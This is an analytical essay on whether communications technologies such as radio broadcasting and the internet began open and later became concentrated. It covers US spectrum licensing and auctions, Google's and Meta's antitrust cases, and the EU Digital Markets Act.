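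The number of educational stations fell from 98 in 1927, about 13 per cent of all stations, to 43 in 1933, about 7 per cent. These percentages imply totals of roughly 750 and 610 stations, so the number of educational stations fell by 56 per cent while the number of other stations fell by about 13 per cent. The commission did not cause all of this decline, because 151 colleges and universities had received licences by the end of 1924 and many had left the air before the commission existed. Many others gave up their licences because they were losing money.

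Concentration among broadcasters came mostly through contracts. A network such as the National Broadcasting Company (NBC), which RCA set up in 1926, sold programmes and advertising to stations owned by others. A national programme costs about the same to make whether one station carries it or a hundred do, so networks would have had an advantage under any system of licences. The commission added to this advantage by giving network affiliates 21 of its 24 clear channels, which other stations had to keep free at night. According to the Supreme Court's 1943 opinion in *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States*, 341 of the country's 660 commercial stations were affiliated with national networks at the end of 1938, and those 341 had more than 97 per cent of night-time broadcasting power.

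Nearly half of the commercial stations had no tie to a national network, but together they had less than 3 per cent of the broadcasting power at night. Most of the loss of access happened around 1927, when the government stopped admitting new broadcasters and closed some existing stations. The networks then came to dominate what listeners heard without owning most of the stations.

In 1941 the FCC restricted the contracts that networks could impose on stations. NBC challenged the rules and lost the case in 1943, as Cato Institute's *Political Spectrum* recounts. That year NBC sold one of its two networks, which became the American Broadcasting Company (ABC).

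### Was licensing a mistake?

In *The Federal Communications Commission*, the economist Ronald Coase (1959) argued that Congress had misunderstood the problem. He argued that scarcity could not justify government control, because nearly everything people buy and sell is scarce. Nobody can grow wheat and park cars on the same land at the same time, and society deals with this by letting someone own the land and sell it. The government could do the same with frequencies by defining rights to them and selling those rights to the highest bidder.

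The strongest evidence for this view is how long officials kept repeating the argument he attacked. In the NBC case the Supreme Court wrote that the spectrum was "simply not large enough to accommodate everybody", and in 1969 it said that private allocation before 1927 had produced chaos. But the chaos lasted only a few months, after the courts had stripped Hoover of his powers. Reason (2024) notes that the Federal Radio Commission itself called 1921 to 1926 "five years of orderly development".

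Coase was wrong, however, about what lawmakers knew. Early in 1926 a Commerce Department lawyer explained to senators how stations bought and sold their places on the air and divided hours by agreement. An article in the *American Economic Review* had proposed private ownership of wavelengths two years earlier. Representative Wallace White, who wrote one of the radio bills, said that courts were bound to recognise the first user's rights if Congress did nothing. Coase was more accurate about auctions. Hazlett's list of proposals to charge for spectrum begins in 1927 with a licence fee, and the first proposal to auction licences dates from 1951.

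### Was it a bargain with the broadcasters?

Thomas Hazlett, an economist who later worked at the FCC, concluded from this evidence that Congress understood property rights and rejected them. In his account, the large broadcasters accepted some political supervision, and in return the government gave them frequencies for free and kept competitors out.

The commission's early decisions fit this account well. In 1925 the leading broadcasters had asked that no new licences be issued, that stations not share hours further, and that existing channels stay the same. They had also voted against extending the band to 2,000 kilohertz, which would have made it about 50% larger. The commission gave them most of what they wanted. If its only aim had been to reduce interference, adding channels would have helped. It refused to extend the band because, it said, listeners would need new receivers, but old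 receivers could still have picked up the stations that stayed in the old band.

Hazlett also suspects that Hoover let the confusion of 1926 continue in order to force Congress to act. Hoover had called an industry conference every year from 1922 to 1925 but called none in 1926, and he refused to organise a voluntary arrangement although nearly all the broadcasters urged him to. This shows that he wanted legislation, but his motive is less clear, since he had openly asked for it for years.

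Hazlett's case is weaker where he treats the Oak Leaves decision as the threat that pushed Congress to act, because it was a temporary order from one trial court. According to Moss and Fein's *Radio Regulation Revisited* (2003), the economist Charlotte Twight objected that Congress had begun moving towards a law months earlier. The historian Hugh Aitken thought the decision could still have set the industry's future if other courts had followed it. The decision probably affected the timing of the law and the December resolution more than the choice to regulate.

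### Was it fear of a few voices?

David Moss and Michael Fein accept that lawmakers understood the property option and that broadcasters gained from the Act. They think Congress rejected private ownership because a market might let one company buy up the stations and control political debate. Hoover told a House committee in 1924 that no single person or group should decide what Americans could hear. Representative Luther Johnson of Texas argued in 1926 that if a trust bought every newspaper, someone could still start another, but if it bought the limited number of radio stations, nobody could.

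Moss and Fein compare a market for frequencies with a market for votes. Selling votes would give them to whoever valued them most, but hardly anyone would accept the result as democratic. Similarly, an efficient allocation of frequencies might leave too few people able to speak to the country. The ban on foreign ownership and the clauses against monopoly support their argument. The ban reduced the number of possible buyers for broadcasters' stations, so it did nothing for the owners' profits.

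The Act's results weaken Moss and Fein's argument. Lawmakers who wanted many voices could have ordered a wider band, and the commission they created closed stations and gave the best channels to network affiliates. Moss and Fein admit that the FCC never achieved the diversity Congress wanted, though they suggest that regulators may have seen bland commercial networks as unlikely to abuse their power. Hazlett (2014), in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*, a sequel to his 1990 article, argues that the re-enactment of 1934 settles the question of what Congress wanted. By then Congress had seen seven years of results and chose to keep the law. But broadcasters had gained influence over those seven years, so the 1934 vote is weaker evidence of what Congress wanted in 1927.

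Moss and Fein's explanation better fits the text of the Act and the speeches, while Hazlett's better fits what the commission did with the Act. Congress could have sincerely feared monopoly and still written a standard so vague that established companies benefited most. Licensing AI models would create the same problem if the companies with the most money and staff found it easiest to qualify.

### Would a market have worked better?

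In *Dispelling Revisionist Myths Regarding Spectrum Property Rights in the 1920s*, Jackson (2023) challenges Coase and Hazlett's shared assumption that property rights would have served the public better than the 1927 Act. He argues that they overlook the poor equipment of the time and how radio waves behaved in the band then in use. After dark, signals in that band can travel hundreds of miles, so a station can cause interference far beyond the area where people hear it well. Jackson concludes that property rights would have brought more service to cities but much less to the countryside, leaving consumers worse off overall.

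This helps explain why clear channels had some public value, since a powerful station on an empty frequency could reach farms that no local station served. In theory, an owner could have cleared a frequency by buying out every other station on it, but that might have meant negotiating with people in many states. Jackson's argument weakens the case that Congress gave up a better system, but it does not explain why Congress chose the one it did.

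### From hearings to auctions

For more than fifty years the commission chose between rival applicants at hearings by comparing how well each would serve the public interest. The winners paid nothing and could later sell their stations at a profit. *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* (Hazlett, 1998) explains why the system lasted. The Constitution limited the government's power to tell broadcasters what to say, but free licences that had to be renewed gave politicians some influence over them. An owner who had paid the market price would have had a stronger claim to independence.

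The system could not cope with mobile telephones, which required over 1,400 local licences. Congress allowed lotteries in 1981, and the FCC used them for mobile licences from 1984 to 1989. Applicants had to appear capable of running a telephone company, so specialist firms mass-produced the engineering plans and financial documents they needed. The FCC received nearly 400,000 applications, or about 280 for each licence. Applicants probably spent between $500 million and $1 billion trying to win licences that were free and could be sold to real telephone companies.

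Congress authorised auctions in 1993, and the first began in July 1994, 67 years after the Radio Act. It sold ten nationwide licences for paging and similar services for $617 million, after 47 rounds of bidding. By April 1996 winning bids had passed $20 billion. The law exempted over-the-air radio and television, which fits Hazlett's explanation, because those licences gave politicians influence over speech. *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase* (Hazlett, Porter and Smith, 2009) estimates that auctions had avoided about $17 billion in welfare losses.

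Auctions opened licensing to companies without political connections, but those companies now needed enough money to buy a licence and build a network. When the FCC offered easy credit to small businesses in a 1996 auction, some of the winners went bankrupt rather than pay. Anyone who qualifies may still bid, but few can afford a national network, so AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon now serve most American mobile customers.

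### Bands that need no licence

In 1985 the FCC allowed low-power devices to use spread-spectrum methods without a licence in three bands, including one around 2.4 gigahertz where microwave ovens already produced radio noise. Spread spectrum distributes a signal across more frequencies than it needs, so it puts little power on any one of them. The devices had to avoid harming licensed services and tolerate any interference they received. Engineers later developed Wi-Fi and Bluetooth to work under these rules.

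Low power prevents much of the interference between Wi-Fi networks. In open air, a signal weakens with the square of the distance. If a laptop is 5 metres from its own router and 50 metres from a neighbour's equally powerful one, the neighbour's signal arrives at (5 ÷ 50)² = 1/100 of the strength, and walls weaken it further. Both households can use the same frequency without knowing about each other. Where signals do overlap, Wi-Fi devices check whether the channel is busy before they transmit. If it is, a device waits until the channel is clear and then for a short random time, so that two waiting devices seldom start together.

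Supporters of a "spectrum commons" think such methods undermine the case for exclusive licences. *Supercommons* (Werbach, 2003) describes the argument as a challenge to both government licensing and private ownership. But spread-spectrum signals still interfere with one another, as Jackson, Pickholtz and Hatfield (2005) explain in *Spread Spectrum Is Good—But It Doesn't Obsolete NBC v. US!*, a reply to the claim that sharing abolishes interference. If twenty of the laptop's neighbours transmitted at once, their combined signal would be a fifth as strong as the one from its own router.

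A market would work badly here for a different reason. *Good and Bad Reasons for Allocating Spectrum* (2023), from the Washington technology policy institute ITIF, points out that the FCC could in theory sell each household the frequencies inside its own walls, but the cost of arranging all those sales would exceed the benefit. Coase himself accepted that running a market can cost more than it is worth. A mobile company that must guarantee service across a city has a better claim to an exclusive licence, because its signals travel much farther and its customers expect them to work everywhere.

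ITIF doubts that crowding in the Wi-Fi bands is a reason to open more spectrum to unlicensed use, comparing this to opening a second field that would soon be overgrazed under the same rules. The comparison is less convincing for short-range devices, because extra channels let neighbours in a block of flats use different ones. ITIF favours unlicensed use at high frequencies, where signals usually travel less far.

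In 2020 the FCC opened 1,200 megahertz around 6 gigahertz to unlicensed devices, more than a thousand times the width of the AM band that broadcasters fought over in 1927. Congress let the FCC's general authority to hold auctions lapse in March 2023 and restored it in July 2025 to run until September 2034. The 2025 law requires the FCC to auction at least 800 megahertz, including 100 megahertz by July 2027, and does not exempt the 6 gigahertz band. Anyone can use that band without a licence under the FCC's current rules, but a future commission could auction licences for part of it.

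## The internet: open protocols and concentrated services

Nobody needs a licence to start a website, and the protocols, or shared rules, that computers follow to exchange data over the internet have been free to use for more than forty years. Yet Google answers about nine in ten American web searches, and Apple and Google make the operating systems on nearly all the world's smartphones. The internet consists of layers, each dependent on those below it, and only some of them have closed. Access networks, the cables and radio links that reach homes and phones, are at the bottom, and the protocols run over them. Companies that host websites or rent out computing power rely on the protocols, and search engines, social media and app stores rely on everything beneath them.

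### A public network that kept business out

The internet grew out of the ARPANET, which the US Defense Department began building in 1969 to connect universities and laboratories that worked for it. Decherney and colleagues say the network was, in its first two decades, a "plaything of university-based computer scientists". In 1986 the National Science Foundation, which funds much American research, opened a network called NSFNET to link its supercomputer centres. NSFNET soon became the internet's main long-distance backbone. Its rules allowed research and education but prohibited most commercial traffic. A company could use it to work with a university but not to sell goods to the public.

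Commercial carriers built their own networks and in 1991 began exchanging traffic directly, so that business data could avoid the NSF's lines. Congress loosened the rules in 1992, and the NSF shut down its backbone on 30 April 1995, leaving private companies to carry the traffic. The internet was at first open to academics but nearly closed to commercial use. A company that wanted to sell online had far more access in 1998 than in 1988, the reverse of the order in Wu's Cycle.

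The private backbone companies had to connect with one another, as the telegraph companies had. Regulators feared that a company with most of the customers could gain by giving its rivals poor connections. In 1998 American and European authorities made MCI sell its internet business before it merged with WorldCom, and in 2000 they opposed the merged company's plan to buy Sprint.

### Why the protocols stayed free

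Under the internet's basic protocols, TCP/IP, a computer splits a message into packets and puts an address on each one. Machines along the way read the address and pass the packet on, and the receiving computer checks that every packet has arrived and puts them in order. The machines in between can do this without identifying whether a packet holds part of an email or a film, so someone can invent a new service without asking the networks to change anything. In his 2010 reply to Scott Woolley's Fortune review of *The Master Switch*, Wu said the internet was the first communications system to build his "separations principle" into its technical design.

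Engineers published the specifications for TCP/IP, and anybody could write software that followed them. The Defense Department had paid for the design, so no company had investors to repay or a patent to defend, as Bell had. The department also paid for a version of TCP/IP that the University of California, Berkeley, distributed with its Unix operating system from 1983. In April 1993 CERN, the European physics laboratory where Tim Berners-Lee invented the web, put its web software in the public domain. That year the University of Minnesota announced it would charge some users for the server software of Gopher, a rival system for finding documents. Many developers moved to the web, although they would have been attracted anyway because web pages could contain links and pictures.

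No company owns the protocols now. Volunteers in the Internet Engineering Task Force maintain TCP/IP and the email standards. Since 2004, participants in the World Wide Web Consortium have had to license any patents essential to its standards free of charge. The Task Force requires participants to disclose their patents but allows them to charge royalties, so free use depends partly on engineers avoiding technology that someone could charge for.

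An open standard does not guarantee newcomers equal treatment. Anyone may run an email server, but the big mailbox providers' spam filters can catch legitimate messages from small, unfamiliar servers. Most people and companies therefore use a large email provider, paid or free.

### Why access networks narrowed

In the 1990s most people reached the internet by telephone. A computer dialled an internet provider's number, and the telephone company had to connect the call like any other. Anyone with a bank of modems could start a provider, and several thousand American companies did. Broadband ran over lines that the cable and telephone companies controlled. In 2002 and 2005 the FCC decided that these companies did not have to open their broadband lines to rival providers, and most of the independents disappeared.

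Comcast and Charter had about 62 million broadband customers at the end of 2024, roughly half the national total, according to Leichtman Research Group. Few households can choose between the two, because cable companies seldom build in each other's areas. Households usually choose between one cable company, one telephone company and, increasingly, wireless service from a mobile carrier.

New providers lost access to this layer, but the services that run on it mostly kept theirs. The FCC adopted network neutrality rules in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and restored them in 2024, and an appeals court struck them down in January 2025. Carriers seldom blocked websites even in the years without federal rules, though by then California and several other states had their own rules.

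### Network effects without interconnection

Email has network effects, as the telephone did, but no single provider owns the resulting advantage. Suppose 90 people use one provider and 10 use another. Because both providers follow the same protocol, each person can email the other 99, so the smaller provider can compete on price or quality.

If two social networks with 90 and 10 members don't exchange messages, a member of the larger can reach 89 people and a member of the smaller only 9. Connecting them would give each member of the larger network 10 more contacts and each member of the smaller network 90 more. The larger company's users would therefore gain little, and the company has a good reason to refuse. Early telephone companies faced the same choice, but their customers had to pay twice for dual service. Social networks are free, so a person can join several, but persuading friends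 to join them too is harder.

App stores have a less direct network effect. Developers write apps for the phones most people own, and people buy phones that have the apps they want. A new phone operating system has to attract both groups at once. Microsoft failed to do this with Windows Phone, despite having far more money than most newcomers.

Economies of scale make entry even harder. Wu noted in 2010 that the cost of launching a rival to Google's search engine had grown, while running an established one was cheap by comparison. A company must copy and index much of the web before it can answer its first query, but it can then spread that cost over all later queries.

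### How Google kept its lead in search

Concentration in search comes mostly from data and default settings. Users can switch search engines by typing a different web address, and they don't need their friends to switch too. A US Department of Justice brief (2026) in its case against Google sets out the trial court's findings on data and defaults. The brief argues for one side, but it states that Google does not challenge most of the facts it relies on.

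A search engine records which results people click, how long they stay and whether they come back to try another link. It uses this data to rank pages, fix misspelled queries and decide which sites to index. Better results attract more users, who bring in more data and advertising money. Google used 13 months of user data to train one of its ranking signals, and Microsoft's Bing would have needed more than 17 years, about 16 times as long, to collect as much. That is close to the ratio of the two companies' shares of American queries.

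Google spent much of the money on distribution. It paid browser makers, phone manufacturers and mobile carriers to make it the default search engine on phones and in browsers. Few people change the default, and many don't know they can. The payments came to $26.3 billion in 2021, almost four times Google's other search costs combined. Google's first licence to Apple was not exclusive, but in 2005, worried that Yahoo might replace it, Google began sharing advertising revenue with Apple in return for being the only default. Apple asked for more freedom in 2009 and 2012, and Google refused. Insull had used exclusive contracts in much the same way when he bought up the right to purchase generators.

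About half of American queries went through defaults that these contracts covered, and another 20 per cent through user-installed copies of Google's Chrome browser. The court found that the contracts deprived rivals of data and discouraged investors. Neeva, a search engine founded by a former Google executive, built its own index but closed within four years of launching. The payments to Apple, $20 billion in 2022, also gave Apple a reason not to build a search engine.

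Google argues that it won because its product is better. MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict* reports the company's claim that Apple and Mozilla "sensibly chose" it because it gave their users the best experience. Market shares partly support this. Google handled nearly 90 per cent of all queries, and 70 per cent of all queries came through the contracts and Chrome. Even if Google received every one of those, it must also have received at least two-thirds of the rest. But some of Google's quality came from data that the contracts helped it collect, so quality and exclusion are hard to separate. Searching stayed free for users, while Google was able to raise the price of text advertisements, often by 5 to 15 per cent at a time.

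### Measuring each layer

The figures below count different things and come from different years, so they show only roughly how much concentration varies between layers.

| Layer | Measure | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web hosting | Share of websites on the largest host | 2025 | Under 10% |
| Web delivery | Share of websites that use Cloudflare | 2025 | About 20% |
| Traffic | Share of data from six large companies | 2023 report | About 48% |
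| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft and Google's shares of spending | Third quarter 2025 | 29%, 20% and 13% |
| Social media | US adults who use YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok | 2025 | 84%, 71%, 50% and 37% |
| Mobile systems | Android's and Apple's shares of phone page views worldwide | 2025 | About 72% and 28% |
| Search | Google's share of US queries | 2020 | Nearly 90% |

Web hosting shows the least concentration. The survey company W3Techs checks which companies host several million of the most visited websites. If no host has more than 10 per cent, the HHI cannot exceed 1,000, and the true figure is much lower because most hosts are tiny. But the survey counts every website equally, however many visitors it has. It also counts separately the companies that stand between a site and its visitors to speed up delivery and block attacks. Cloudflare is by far the largest of these, and when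 its systems failed for several hours in November 2025, many people could not use services including X and ChatGPT.

Sandvine, which sells equipment to network operators, measured the amount of data passing through its customers' networks. The combined share of Google, Netflix, Meta, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft fell from 57 per cent in its 2022 report to 48 per cent a year later. Netflix has a large share of traffic but a tiny share of websites because video uses so much data. The increase in concentration is clearer over a longer period. A 2010 study by Craig Labovitz and colleagues found that about 150 of the internet's tens of thousands of networks were the source of half the traffic between networks.

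The cloud figures, from Synergy Research Group, are shares of business spending on rented computing power and related services. The three largest suppliers contribute 29² + 20² + 13² = 1,410 points to the HHI. No other supplier had more than about 4 per cent, so the rest could add at most about 150. That makes cloud computing moderately concentrated, and the same companies supply much of the computing power behind AI.

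The mobile figures come from StatCounter, which counts visits to more than a million websites that carry its code, and they imply an HHI of about 6,000. According to the Justice Department's brief, Google had 80 per cent of search queries in the United States in 2009 and 89 per cent in 2020, when Bing had 6 per cent. The HHI for search therefore rose from between 6,400 and 6,800 to almost 8,000. StatCounter put Google's worldwide share at about 90 per cent in 2025, but its count excludes questions that people ask a chatbot instead.

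The social media figures come from a Pew Research Center survey of about 5,000 American adults. They add up to far more than 100 per cent because people use several services, so they can't be used to calculate an HHI. Any market share for social media depends on which services count as substitutes, and the antitrust case against Meta has so far been decided on that question.

Websites need digital certificates to encrypt their connections. The market for these certificates is highly concentrated, but access is wide, as it was with the early Post Office. W3Techs found in 2025 that more than half of the sites with a certificate had obtained it from Let's Encrypt, so the market's HHI is above 2,500. But Let's Encrypt is a non-profit that gives certificates away, and before it started in 2015 most sites had to buy them.

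### The forecast that Wu and Woolley made in 2010

Scott Woolley's 2010 review of *The Master Switch* in Fortune argued that the internet would not go the way of the telephone and radio, because digital technology had broken the Cycle. In his view, scarce capacity and high prices had given the owners of twentieth-century networks their power, and abundant capacity had ended it. Long-distance calling had been a $109 billion business in 2000 and had lost about half its revenue within ten years. Verizon had lost 2.5 million landline customers in the previous year. Apple's app store and Google's Android had taken control of mobile phones away from the carriers. Woolley saw no reason for a network neutrality law, because open networks were spreading without one.

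Three days later Wu replied that the question "remains open". He thought the internet might be different because its layers were separate and Americans had become more suspicious of very large organisations. Venture capitalists also funded challengers such as Skype, whereas J. P. Morgan had denied credit to Bell's rivals. But he said network effects and economies of scale still favoured dominant firms, as did products that cost a lot to create and little to supply. His examples were social networking, where Facebook's value grew with its membership, and Google's search engine. He also noted that Yahoo, Microsoft and AOL had lost dominant positions.

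Woolley was right about telephone calls. Mobile phones and internet calling have nearly eliminated long-distance charges, and carriers no longer decide what software their customers install. He was also mostly right that websites would stay reachable without a neutrality law. But some of his evidence was about the telephone companies' profits and share prices, which can fall while a market stays concentrated. AT&T and Verizon lost their old businesses but are now two of the three large mobile carriers.

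His example of the app store was partly right. Phone owners gained many more apps to choose from, and any developer could submit one, but Apple decided which apps its customers could install and took up to 30 per cent of sales. Android's code was free to copy, but a manufacturer that wanted Google's Play Store had to put Google's search box on the home screen. Control over phones had moved from the carriers to the companies that make the operating systems.

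Wu was right about search. Google's share of American queries rose after he wrote, and his hope for venture capital failed there, since the trial court found that investors treated search as a "no fly zone". He had also warned that investors would back monopoly if it paid better. His remark that social networking seemed to favour a single firm has held up less well. Facebook grew to billions of users and bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. But TikTok attracted a huge audience by choosing videos for people whether or not their friends had joined, which made Facebook's network of friends less of an advantage. Neither man mentioned cloud computing, which Amazon had been selling since 2006.

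Wu's predictions have held up better than Woolley's, but they were also safer, because Wu set no date and gave no probability, while Woolley made an unqualified prediction about the century. Wu's specific claims relied on the economics of search and social networking and hardly at all on the history of radio. He could learn from the older cases that an open system could close, but not which layer would close.

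### The case against Google

Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search advertising. The government wanted him to make Google sell Chrome and to ban most of its payments for search traffic. In September 2025 he refused both. He found the link between the illegal contracts and Google's dominance too weak to justify forcing a sale of Chrome, and he feared that a payment ban would hurt the browser makers and phone companies that depend on the money.

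Under his order, Google may still pay to be the default, but its partners must be free to change the default each year. MediaPost's *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Seeks To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate* reports that the ban on exclusive deals lasts six years and also covers Google's Gemini AI app. Google must also give qualified competitors a one-time copy of some of its index data, share some user data, and supply them with search results and text advertisements for five years. AI companies that plan to compete in search can qualify. The order resembles the part of the AT&T settlement that made the network's owner deal fairly with outsiders, but it does not include a breakup like the one that removed the owner's incentive to treat them unfairly.

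Both sides appealed, and Google wants the verdict overturned. The Justice Department accepts that Google will keep Chrome but still wants the payment ban. It argues that chatbots may be the first serious threat to Google in years, and that Google could use its profits to buy the defaults that a challenger would need. The two sides asked the appeals court to hear argument as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They are also fighting in the lower court over what the order requires. Google complains that the government wants measures the judge never intended, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

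In a separate case, Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally monopolised tools for selling online advertising, but in September 2026 she too declined to order a sale. Vaheesan (2026) argues in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that the remedies do not match the offences. He works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both cases. His complaint fits the record on breakups, as Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* counts three failed attempts by federal agencies to split up a large technology company and no successes. But no one yet knows whether the data sharing required by the search order will help rivals, because Google asked for that part to wait until the appeal is over.

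### The case against Meta

The third failure was the Federal Trade Commission's attempt to make Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp. The commission argued that Meta had bought them to protect a monopoly in "personal social networking", meaning services people use to keep up with friends and family. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that Meta did not hold a monopoly, because TikTok and YouTube now competed with it for people's time.

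The commission has asked the appeals court to revive the case. Meta answered that friends' posts are less than 15 per cent of what people see in Facebook's feed and 5 per cent in Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). If most of what users watch comes from strangers, a video app is a close substitute. But the purchases may still have done harm, since Instagram might have become a strong rival on its own in the years before TikTok arrived. The commission sued in 2020, eight years after the Instagram purchase, and the ruling came five years later, by which time the market had changed.

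### Europe's Digital Markets Act

European lawmakers tried to avoid such delays by writing the rules in advance. The Digital Markets Act, whose main duties took effect in March 2024, applies to companies that the European Commission designates as "gatekeepers", usually because a service has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission doesn't need to prove that a company has a monopoly. A gatekeeper may not rank its own services above rivals' and must let app developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere.

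In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million, Google's first penalty under the Digital Markets Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty*). About €460 million was for favouring its own services in search results and €430 million for restrictions on Play Store developers (Chris, 2026, *Google muss wegen DMA-Verstößen 890 Millionen zahlen*). The total was about $1 billion, a twentieth of what Google paid Apple in 2022. Google risked further penalties of up to 5 per cent of its global revenue if it did not comply within 60 days (Rao, 2026, *Google is facing a $1 billion fine over Play Store and Search*). Google told Rao that the changes it had already made to search had cut travel bookings, and that the Play Store demands would let apps avoid its security checks.

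American courts have opened app stores in lawsuits between private companies. In 2025 an appeals court upheld a verdict for Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, and an order requiring Google to open its Play Store to competing stores. The US Supreme Court's *For the Session Beginning January 11, 2027* (2026) schedules argument in Epic's separate case against Apple for January 11.

The European Act also requires something closer to the old remedy of interconnection. WhatsApp must exchange messages with smaller services that ask for it, which would let a new service's customers reach WhatsApp users who have never heard of that service. WhatsApp began connecting to two small services, BirdyChat and Haiku, in late 2025. However, WhatsApp users must turn on the connection, so customers of the smaller services can't reach those who keep the default setting.

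## When technologies closed, stayed open or reopened

Printing, electricity and radio broadcasting began open to almost anyone with enough money, but the telephone, the telegraph and the internet did not. Bell's patents shut competitors out of the telephone, Morse's patent covered the telegraph until his manager sold it off in pieces, and the publicly funded internet backbone kept most business traffic out. The claim that technologies begin open therefore holds for three of these six cases.

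All six technologies later closed by a loose test, which requires only that some important layer became concentrated. Four also meet a strict test, which requires that a single firm, cartel or licensing body controlled access across the whole country for at least ten years.

| Technology | Access at the start | What closed | Years to closure | Main mechanism | Who acted | What reopened it | Loose / strict |
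|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing (England) | Open in law, costly to enter | Access | 81 (1476–1557) | Royal charter | Crown and Stationers' Company | End of licensing, 1695 | Yes / yes |
| Telegraph (US) | Under patent, with many owners | Concentration, then access | 20 (1846–1866) | Mergers | Western Union | The telephone | Yes / yes |
| Telephone (US) | Closed until 1894 | Access and concentration | 0, then 27 (1894–1921) | Patents, then mergers | Bell, Independents, Congress | Patent expiry, 1894; breakup, 1984 | Yes / yes |
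| Electricity (US) | Open, with a city franchise | Local access, national concentration | 43 or fewer (1882–1925) | Scale and exclusive territories | Utilities and state commissions | Laws of 1978 and 1992, for generation only | Yes / no |
| Radio broadcasting (US) | Open | Access, then concentration | 7 (1920–1927) | Licences | Congress, Federal Radio Commission | Unlicensed bands, 1985; auctions, 1994 | Yes / yes |
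| Internet | Closed to most business until 1991 | Concentration in search, phones and cloud | 18 or fewer (1991–2009, search) | Data, default contracts, network effects | Google, Apple and others | Nothing yet in search | Yes / no |

### How long closing took

The intervals depend on which events mark the start and the end. Printing took 81 years to close if the end is the charter, or 110 if it is the decree of 1586. Electricity took 25 years if closure began with the first state commissions in 1907, or 43 if it began when every large city had a single private supplier.

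The telephone market's closing is the hardest to date. The table uses 1921, when Congress exempted telephone mergers from the antitrust laws, but Gabel and Weiman (1998), in *Historical Perspectives on Competition and Interconnection Between Local Exchange Companies*, put the turning point at 1907. Bell's own share of telephones was still only 55 per cent in 1914. Including the Independents that had signed up as Bell's sublicensees, the share was 85 per cent, up from 63 per cent in 1907. Two-thirds of the Independents' telephones were therefore already part of Bell's network in 1914, and using that year as the closing date would cut the interval from 27 years to 20.

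In these cases, later technologies did not consistently close faster than earlier ones. Printing took 81 years to close, the telegraph 20, the telephone 27, electricity 43, radio 7 and internet search up to 18.

### Borderline codings

The telephone is the clearest case of strict closure. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) reports that the Bell System had more than 85 per cent of both local and long-distance service in 1974. A reader could reverse the classification of any of the other five cases.

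Printing in England can be counted as a technology that closed, because the Stationers' Company held its exclusive right for 84 years without a break and that right changed who could print. *The road to incorporation* (2014) reports that the Company's members owned only seven of England's twenty-one printing houses in 1549. Under the charter, the owners of the other fourteen had to join the Company or hold a royal patent. But English readers could still buy books from Dutch presses, and Deazley cites Cyndia Clegg's estimate that the authorities tried to suppress or punish fewer than 1 per cent of the books printed in England between 1603 and 1625. The Company controlled who printed much more firmly than the government controlled what they printed, so a reader interested in censorship might say that printing stayed open. A reader considering Europe as a whole would say the same, since no ruler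 controlled all the presses of the Holy Roman Empire.

Western Union had over 90 per cent of the telegraph market after 1866 and, according to Nonnenmacher's *History of the U.S. Telegraph Industry*, dominated every state. But it had no legal power to keep others out. Jay Gould had a rival company running by 1874, eight years after the final mergers, and the Postal Telegraph Company survived from the 1880s until 1945. A reader who thinks one lasting competitor is enough to break control would code the telegraph "no".

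Radio meets the strict test because a federal commission decided who could broadcast. In its first annual report, the Federal Radio Commission (1927) counted 732 stations on 89 wavelengths. One commissioner said the commission could tell several hundred applicants for new stations only that it saw "no present hope for you". "Yes" is the better answer because the commission could have made more room and chose not to. A reader could call this rationing instead of closure, since any rule will exclude half the applicants if a city has room for twenty stations and forty want to broadcast.

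Electricity gets a "no" because no company or agency controlled it nationwide. But nearly every household had only one possible supplier, so the answer would be "yes" if the test were whether customers lacked a choice, not whether a single body had taken that choice away.

Whether the internet closed depends on how much of it counts as one technology. Google has dominated American search since at least 2009, so search on its own comes close to meeting the strict test. But nobody needs Google's permission to put up a website or send an email. Splitting the internet into layers would replace the single "no" with several cases, some closed and others, such as web hosting, still open.

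Reversing the codings for electricity and the internet raises the strict count from four to six, while reversing those for printing, the telegraph and radio lowers it from four to one. These changes require only a different reading of the word "control", not new facts. The loose count stays at six, but because every case passes the loose test, it can't help identify what causes closure.

### Conditions that went with closure

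In electricity and in search, fixed costs were large relative to the market, which gave the biggest producer an advantage. The telephone industry closed even though its costs did not follow this pattern. A Bell engineer quoted by Gabel and Weiman said that with manual switchboards, the cost of service rose "in a rapidly increasing ratio" as an exchange added subscribers.

Telegraph and telephone services were also more valuable when they reached more people, which should favour a single connected network. Yet the telephone grew fastest while companies refused to connect their networks. Between 1894 and 1907 the number of telephones per thousand people grew by 23.7 per cent a year, and Bell's average price for local service fell from over $70 in 1894 to about $31 in 1910. After 1907, as the companies began to connect, growth dropped to 5.1 per cent a year, lower than under the patent monopoly.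 Gabel and Weiman argue that the agreements to connect divided the market between the companies, so they didn't have to compete as hard for new subscribers. Growth would probably have slowed anyway, because by then the companies had reached most of the places that had been without service.

This finding seems to conflict with email, where connection lets small providers survive. The difference is probably who set the terms. Email providers follow a public standard that no company owns, while many Independents connected as Bell's sublicensees and followed Bell's technical standards.

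Exclusive rights helped to close three of the four strictly closed technologies: printing through the Stationers' charter, the telephone through Bell's patents and radio through licences. In the telegraph, the effect of patents was mixed. Morse's patent did not prevent 75 companies from forming after its owners split it up. But in 1852 the Supreme Court ruled that Bain's telegraph infringed the patent, and companies using Bain's system merged with Morse companies across the country. By 1857 most of the regional monopolies owned both the Morse and the House patents, so patents cannot explain why it was Western Union that absorbed the others. A patent closes an industry more reliably when a single owner keeps all the rights to it, as Bell did.

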